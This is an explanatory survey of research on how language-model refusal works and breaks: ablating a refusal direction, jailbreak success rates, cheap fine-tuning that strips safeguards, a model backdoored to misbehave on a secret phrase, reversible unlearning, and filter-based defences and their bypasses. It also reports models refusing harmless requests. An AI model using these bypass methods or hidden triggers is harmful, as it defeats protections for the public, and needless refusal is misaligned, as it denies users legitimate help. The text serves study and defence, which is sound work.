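In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, refuse requests. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change in those numbers, such as some rising while others fall. The researchers compared the numbers for harmful and harmless instructions and, in each model, identified one direction that separated the two and also controlled refusal.

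"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024) traced refusal in chat models to a single direction in their internal activations. When the researchers removed this direction from a model's activations, the model stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction took little compute, needed no examples of harmful answers and had little effect on the models' other abilities. It does require access to the weights, which are public for open-weight models.

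Results varied more between models on a second set of 159 harmful requests. With each model's standard instructions in place and the direction erased, one Qwen model gave harmful answers to 84 percent of the requests, while the largest Llama 2 model did so for only 4 percent. Without those instructions, the Llama model's figure rose to 63 percent, so refusal depends largely on the direction but also on the instructions a model is given.

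Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety training does more than attach a small filter that can be removed to recover the original model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, including crime, hate speech, missing information and tasks the model cannot do. Each set had its own direction in the models' internal activations, and some directions were almost unrelated to each other. Erasing the safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. At a finer level, the researchers found a core of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to a subject or style.

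*Minionese* (2026) reviews two further findings. One group of researchers found families of directions that can each control refusal. Another found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and may still represent the request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

Erasing a single direction in a language model can switch off refusal, even though refusal depends on knowledge of harm spread through the network, some of it probably from pretraining. Unlike removing a separate filter, erasing the direction changes calculations that the model uses for its answers, and the result is not the base model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats such accounts of what safety training does inside a model as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not settled explanations.

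The four explanations are compatible. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization describe which requests get past the training, while the other two, about first words and directions, describe what the training changed. All four are based on models from 2024 or earlier, so they may fit current models less well.

### How well refusal holds in 2026

Training a language model to refuse plain harmful requests is now relatively easy. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Safe Data* that even models with 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, refused nearly all direct requests after ordinary safety training, although attacks could still make them comply. Useful tests therefore measure how a model responds to someone who keeps trying after a refusal.

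*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced two kinds of attack on every request, 15,652 attempts in all. In one, another AI model used the target's replies to search for a wording that worked. The other was a single persuasive rewording. An automatic scorer picked out apparent successes, and five AI models from different companies judged them. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four judges found the answer harmful.

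| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Automated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

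Fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates have almost stopped working. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Fable 5. Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1. In 2023, one encoding worked on a third of requests to GPT-4. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop. Developers seem to have removed much of the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described, at least for disguises they know about.

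Persuasion is harder to deal with because it exploits the model's responsiveness to users' reasons, which developers want. A novelist, a fraud investigator and a criminal may all ask how a fraud works, and a useful model should help the first two. Refusal training has to teach the model to judge stated reasons that it usually cannot check.

Newer models are not always safer. Persuasion succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 than against its predecessor, Fable 5, though failures on child-safety requests under automated search fell by almost half. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the overall difference is uncertain, and he considers its direction more reliable.

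The measured failure rate also depends heavily on the judging rule. Opus 4.8 would have failed 10.39 percent of the time if one of the five judges had been enough to count a failure, and 1.37 percent if all five had needed to agree. Under the one-judge rule, it would also have done slightly worse than Fable 5.1. The judges saw only what the automatic scorer had flagged, so they could not catch successful jailbreaks it had missed, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that jailbreak rates depend on the number of attempts, the judge and the defences in place, so a rate from one study is a poor guide to a model in another.

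Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's harmful answers and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker wanted. In the Llama 2 experiments, answers that opened with a refusal were almost always safe. A judge who reads only the opening would now miss many failures.

### Harmless requests refused

Refusal training also produces false positives, in which the model refuses harmless requests. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question when Wei and colleagues put it inside one of their role-play attacks. Its training had apparently taught it to refuse prompts in that format as well as harmful requests.

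Joad and colleagues measured this trade-off in three small open-weight models. They strengthened each of the 11 refusal directions in turn and counted refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. With every direction, both counts rose together until the models refused nearly everything. The choice of direction affected how a model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information, much more than which prompts it refused.

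The same trade-off may explain some of the results for frontier models. In Franco's study, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44 percent of the attempts, and each empty reply counted as a success for the defence. A model that never answered anyone would therefore get a perfect score. When Franco counted only attempts that received a reply, most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under automated search disappeared. Its resistance to persuasion is more impressive, because that advantage remained among the attempts it answered. Franco did not test harmless requests, so his results cannot show how many legitimate users Fable 5 would have turned away.

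The experiments by Joad and colleagues do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable. They made the models more likely to refuse by altering their internal processing without retraining them, and such a crude change cannot teach a model to tell a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it.

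## Changing the weights: fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It adjusts the same weights as refusal training did, so it can change a safeguard as easily as any other learned behavior. Someone who can fine-tune a model can therefore train away its refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak, which works without changing the weights.

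Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without outside controls. A safety classifier works only if requests pass through it, and people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) contrasts this with a model that stays on its developer's computers, where the developer can see who is using it and can restrict or withdraw it. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

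Customers can also retrain some closed models, because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still inspect the examples and filter the answers.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both kinds of access. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and a small Llama 2 chat model on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 rate the answers, and counted only those with the worst possible rating.

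Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. Ten examples raised Llama 2's share from 0.3 to 50 percent, and 50 examples raised it to 80 percent. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples. Ten examples cannot teach a model much about crime, so most of the information in the harmful answers must already have been in the models' weights.

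Inspecting customers' training examples did not prevent this. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions, and the checks on its fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, so a better filter was possible. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which no tool flagged, and training on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers to 87.3 percent. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and the company may have tightened its checks since.

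Customers with no bad intentions could also weaken a model's refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary examples of helpful answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2.

Later models have the same weakness. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Illusory Safety* (February 2025) that it affected GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek R1 with 70 billion weights. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on ten harmful examples still made small Gemma and Qwen models comply with more than 70 percent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning away the safeguards of Kimi K2.5, a much larger Chinese model, cost $500, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*.

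The broadest test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer. The researchers altered each model in nine ways and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they helped with a harmful request. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. Greater size did not protect models. Under the same attack, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, and one with 8 billion scored 0.83.

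Hossain and colleagues counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without that limit, the most damaging settings cut one Qwen model's accuracy from 59 to 18 percent. A model that impaired may agree to any request but give a criminal little useful help.

### How harmless training weakens refusal

Whether fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the subject of the examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with was at least 10 percentage points higher than in the original. Training on general instructions or programming tasks usually had this effect, while training on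 maths problems or medical questions mostly did not. For example, Llama 3.1 still refused to explain how to rob a bank after training on maths, but began to write a plan after the same amount of training on general instructions.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with. Each model had 15 fine-tuned versions, made by training a small set of added weights.

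| Model | Original | Versions with weakened refusal | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 versions) | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9 versions) | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4 versions) | 1.7–15.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9 versions) | 0.3–1.0% |

Repeating the same training with different random choices also changed the result by up to 26 percentage points, so a company that finds one fine-tuned model safe in testing has little evidence that the next one will be safe.

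Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models had stopped recognising harm. They trained a probe on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions. The probes still separated the two almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. But in the models with weakened refusal, the probes typically missed 39 percent of harmful requests just before the answer began, and they missed more in the models that complied more.

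The models therefore seem to recognise harm but fail to act on it. A probe can only show that a network contains information, not that the network uses it, so the probe results are strong evidence that the models have not forgotten what is harmful, but weaker evidence about what goes wrong instead. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the geometry of the weights, and locates the damage in the network's later layers, where recognising harm would normally lead to a refusal.

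Other researchers have tried to explain why training on harmless examples disrupts refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found comparable damage whether the training examples were those that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. This is evidence against the suggestion that a few conflicting examples in an otherwise harmless set cause the damage, and that a company could prevent it by leaving them out.

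*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation of how fine-tuning can weaken safety even without bad examples. Refusal depends on a small set of directions in which the weights can change. The first steps of harmless training may avoid these directions, but the path of training curves towards them in later steps. The paper proves that some loss of safety is inevitable under certain conditions. Cao and colleagues' maths and medical results suggest that the loss can still be very small over a short training run.

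### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the difference in size between the pretraining and safety training data. A model learns from trillions of words in pretraining and from far fewer in safety training. The paper argues that almost any later disturbance will therefore move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a tendency it calls elasticity.

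Their proof treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts the next word well can store a text in very little space, because it needs extra space only where a word surprises it. How well it compresses a set of texts therefore measures how well it has learned them. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining set D₁ and a small safety set D₂, and someone adds a much smaller set D₃. Its compression of both older sets gets worse, and the rates are related by

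rate for D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate for D₁

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the sets, and ≈ leaves out a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the safety set, the model loses what it learned from the safety examples roughly 10,000 times faster than what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weak spring far more than the stiff one.

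The proof assumes that the model fits all three sets together, each in proportion to its size. But developers train on them one after another, and recent examples can influence the model far out of proportion to their number. The proof also assumes that the texts follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical weakness.

In one of two tests of the idea, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the earlier ones to imitate the later ones and the later ones to imitate the earlier ones. Training later snapshots to imitate earlier ones produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes below one percent. The earlier snapshots may simply have written text that was easier to imitate.

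In the other experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster at first and then more slowly. The initial decline was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in versions of one small model with more pretraining, which is the most direct evidence for the theory because those versions differed in the amount of pretraining.

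Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, saw the same rebound and found that it can also improve behaviour. After they trained models to misbehave, a few steps of training on ordinary answers removed most of the misbehaviour. Elasticity can explain this too, if the models behaved reasonably well before the bad training.

Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores returned to their starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned faster. The earlier training had left a trace that their behaviour did not show, so reversing it had not simply returned them to their pretrained state.

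Models that had learned to refuse from very similarly worded examples also lost their safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training was unrelated to safety. The size of the data cannot explain this, or why 1,600 maths problems usually left refusal intact in Cao and colleagues' experiments while 1,600 general instructions did not. Models probably do tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, but the content of the new examples seems to matter at least as much.

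*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to combine the two ideas. It proposes that the pull is strongest for examples where the model's own predictions differ most from the answers it is learning. The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* are evidence against selecting examples this way, though the two papers may rank examples by different measures.

### Unlearning

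Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning can make it available again. Unlearning is meant to remove it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, provided an unlearning method and a widely used test of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

The method trains a model so that its internal numbers become meaningless when it reads about these subjects and stay the same when it reads about anything else. In a model with 7 billion weights, the method lowered the score on the biology questions from about 64 to 31 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point.

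These scores show that the model no longer gives the right answers, but it may still have the knowledge. Readers will leave a library without a book whether the library has destroyed it or only removed its entry from the catalogue, but in the second case, anyone who restores the entry can find the book.

Several studies suggest that unlearning mostly makes knowledge harder to retrieve, while leaving it in the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that the WMDP method had suppressed. The examples could not have taught the model any weapons science. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it on general information about the series. Afterwards,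 the model could again reproduce passages word for word.

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them only on the others. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, so models that had really lost the tested facts would still have failed. Instead, retraining restored 88 percent of their pre-unlearning accuracy.

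Progress since then has been limited. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The lasting traces that Huang and colleagues found may explain why models relearn so quickly.

One approach does seem to remove knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took an unlearned model, damaged a copy of it with random noise, and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learned the behavior in those answers, but much less of the unwanted knowledge still stored in the unlearned model. On small artificial tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The method used 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to train such a model from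 scratch, so it lost most of the computational advantage that makes unlearning attractive.

Unlearning that only hides knowledge can still be useful in a closed model, because it adds another obstacle for customers who can only send requests and cannot retrain the model. It gives little protection once the weights are public.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model's safeguards working when someone fine-tunes it. The best-known method, TAR, resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack is less effective.

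Researchers disagree about how well such methods work because they test them differently. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to a test could reverse its result. For example, shuffling the attacker's training examples defeated one defence that had looked durable.

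Tests of image classifiers had already shown that a single weak attack can be misleading, so *TamperBench* tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack and model. Under this test, the published TAR version of a Llama 3 model had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Its score on the general knowledge test fell from 45 percent to 18 percent. About 8 points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

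Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences reduced Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to 7 to 9 percent, where guessing among ten options would give about 10 percent. These models still gave harmful answers after an attack.

Defences did better against mild attacks. In one test, only 2 percent of the attacker's examples were harmful and the training was short. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of a Qwen model after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Tamper resistance may therefore help a company whose customer data contains a few bad examples, but so far it does little against someone who wants to remove the safeguards and can choose the training examples.

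An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that other simple methods, including erasing the direction that controls refusal, still worked on models hardened against fine-tuning.

### Repair after fine-tuning

Unlearning fails when it hides a capability without removing it. If fine-tuning likewise only hides a model's safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, a company may be able to restore that behaviour without repeating the safety training.

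In 2023 Qi and colleagues tried adding refusals to a customer's training data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 91.8 percent of requests. Adding 100 safe examples reduced this to 23 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. Testing the model after fine-tuning was not reliable either. The researchers trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 63.3 percent of requests with the phrase but only 4.2 percent of ordinary requests, so it would have looked fairly safe in a test.

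A newer method repairs the weights after a customer fine-tunes the model. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) simulated harmful fine-tuning to produce a series of increasingly damaged models. As the damage grew, they trained a single patch, a small set of added weights, to restore refusals at every stage without harming ordinary tasks. The company prepares the patch once and adds it to every customer's copy of the same base model.

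After various kinds of harmful training, two models with 8 and 9 billion weights gave safe answers to between 1 and 20 percent of harmful requests. The patch raised this to between 94 and 100 percent and changed accuracy on the customers' own tasks by at most 1.7 points. Older repairs were much less consistent. SafeDelta, for example, restored safe answers to at least 98 percent when the customer had mixed harmful examples with a normal task, but to no more than 44 percent when all the examples were harmful.

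These are excellent results for a control added so late, though the safety figures come from an automatic judge. The method also depends on the company keeping the weights private, because someone who has downloaded the model will not install a patch that stops it from doing what they want.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers made models less safe by training them to reason. Smaller models trained to reason like DeepSeek R1 became good at maths but answered about 30 to 45 percent of harmful requests. Adding safety instructions or examples to the prompt helped, but it also reduced performance. One such method lowered a model's harmful answers on one test from 33 to 17 percent and its accuracy on maths problems from 88 to 77 percent.

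When the researchers disabled the parts of the network most involved in reasoning, the models became much safer. Disabling randomly chosen parts of the same kind made no difference. They concluded that the new reasoning skill had masked the safe behaviour without deleting it. They then trained a few added weights to restore that behaviour on harmful requests, and reported a large improvement in safety with no loss of reasoning ability.

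### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the businesses that use open models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism when FAR.AI tested it in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in each area. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

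The testers sent their requests through DeepSeek's own service, without changing the weights, and the three attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. The quickest was a jailbreak already posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek could block it on its own service with a filter or an update, but it can't update the copies people have downloaded. Since even these requests succeeded, an attacker has little reason to bother with fine-tuning.

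How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Hossain and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones. Forkast reported on a test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before its developer released the weights in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

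Most people who download these models have ordinary uses for them. In November 2026 The Record covered a report in which the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs considered this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years.

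Businesses usually customise a model by fine-tuning it, and they are more likely to accidentally stop it refusing harmful requests than to face a deliberate attack. A company that trains a model to answer customers' questions will normally check whether the answers have improved, but unless it also retests the refusals, it will not notice that the model now helps with fraud.

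## Filters placed around a language model

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can filter both requests and answers, and can improve the filter without retraining the model. But the filter uses extra computing power and blocks some harmless requests.

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its own filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), targeted universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone with no scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a single lucky answer would be of little use. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question, would in effect give that person a model with no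 safeguards.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that defines what the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed subjects include high-school chemistry and common medicines, and the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list matters because a classifier trained only on the forbidden subjects might block anything that mentions a chemical.

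A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes requests and answers of every kind on the list. Other programs translate these examples, rephrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The researchers add harmless requests so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new danger appears, they can quickly change the rules and generate a new training set. But the examples can only include kinds of disguise that a person or a model has already thought of. The same limit causes mismatched generalization in refusal training.

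The researchers fine-tune two language models on these examples, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the request and also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore start reading an answer before the model has finished it.

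### A strict prototype and a usable version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 jailbreaks that participants submitted got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

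The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The thousands of hours of testing therefore show that a very strict filter can resist attack, which is less surprising than if a usable filter had done so. One apparently successful attack resulted from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Leveson's point about valves applies here because the classifier worked, but the system around it failed to stop the output.

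The next version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed subjects. Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86 percent of them with refusal training alone, and to 4.4 percent with the classifiers. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, which partly explains why the unfiltered model did so badly.

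The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the filter is most likely to inconvenience people using the model for legitimate chemical work.

Those 10,000 attempts were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can learn from each failure. In February 2025 Anthropic therefore invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past at least one, spending about 3,700 hours in all. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. The company paid the four winners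 $55,000. Most of the successful methods disguised the harmful content or placed it in a role-play.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could fix a weakness or investigate a customer who kept setting off the filter. Even so, the result showed that a filter with a 95 percent success rate on a fixed test could fail within days against people who adapted to it.

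### Judging the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced many of the remaining failures to the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. If a user and a model agree to call a dangerous chemical by the name of a food, the answer looks like a recipe to a classifier that has not read the request. Other attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless text. An attacker who got past the filter with such disguises would often get worse help, because they also made the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

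The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. It was more robust but cost 50 percent more to run. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. Many false alarms are acceptable from this first classifier because it only passes suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier and never blocks anything itself.

In the final version, a probe does this first check by calculating a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. For one of Google's Gemma models, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The researchers average the probe's score over several tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

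Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on whole conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation can begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give the shared opening a score of about 50 percent. They therefore gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This let the probe score the opening as harmless without a penalty, while penalizing confident false alarms heavily.

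If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system decides using both scores, weighted almost equally. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, even though all of them learned from the same kind of examples. This is some evidence that software-only layers of defence can still fail for different reasons.

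The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The computing figures are for the filter alone, with the older design set at 100.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
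| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. It also reports 87 percent fewer refusals, but that compares the new figure of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

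The evidence on robustness is more limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious jailbreak, which did not work on all eight questions. If the final design were no better than the oldest one, the 198,000 attempts against it would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Attackers found 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts against the three newer designs combined, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is stronger evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

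### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless even when its error rates are low, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 0.1 percent of which are harmful, and its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others. The filter would block 9,900 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

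| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless requests | 49,950 | 9,940,050 | 9,990,000 |
| All requests | 59,850 | 9,940,150 | 10,000,000 |

The filter misses only 100 harmful requests, but it blocks 49,950 harmless ones. Of the 59,850 blocks, 9,900 are correct, or about one in six. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

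share of blocks that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Anthropic's newest design has a refusal rate of about 0.05 percent. If f, the share of harmless requests blocked, fell to that level, wrong blocks would drop to 4,995 and about two in three blocks would be correct. But if only one request in 100,000 were harmful, the same filter would make about 50 wrong blocks for every correct one. Catching more harmful requests would barely change this, since the filter already catches 99 percent of them.

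A filter that wrongly interrupts one answer does the user little harm. Mistakenly closing the user's account or reporting them to the police would do much more, so a company needs better evidence than a single block before it does either.

The 100 missed requests are also not a random sample, because a person whose request the filter blocks can reword it and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 wordings would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The filter therefore works much better if the company also notices customers who trigger it repeatedly.

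### When the filter is weaker than the model

Companies run the filter on every request, so they want it to cost much less than the model. This usually means a smaller network, which may not be able to interpret everything the model can. Wei and colleagues warned in their study of jailbreaks that a filter cannot block a message it cannot decode. This would explain failures that developers could not prevent by building the filter more carefully or starting earlier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same examples, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks, which is consistent with this explanation.

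*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any source of varied, harmless requests, there can be a language model, and a way of writing harmful requests for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

The proof depends on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a predictable amount of time and that extra computers cannot speed up. In the puzzle they use, one squares a number r a total of t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is

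r^(2^t) mod n

The number n is the product of two primes, p and q, which only the puzzle's maker knows. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

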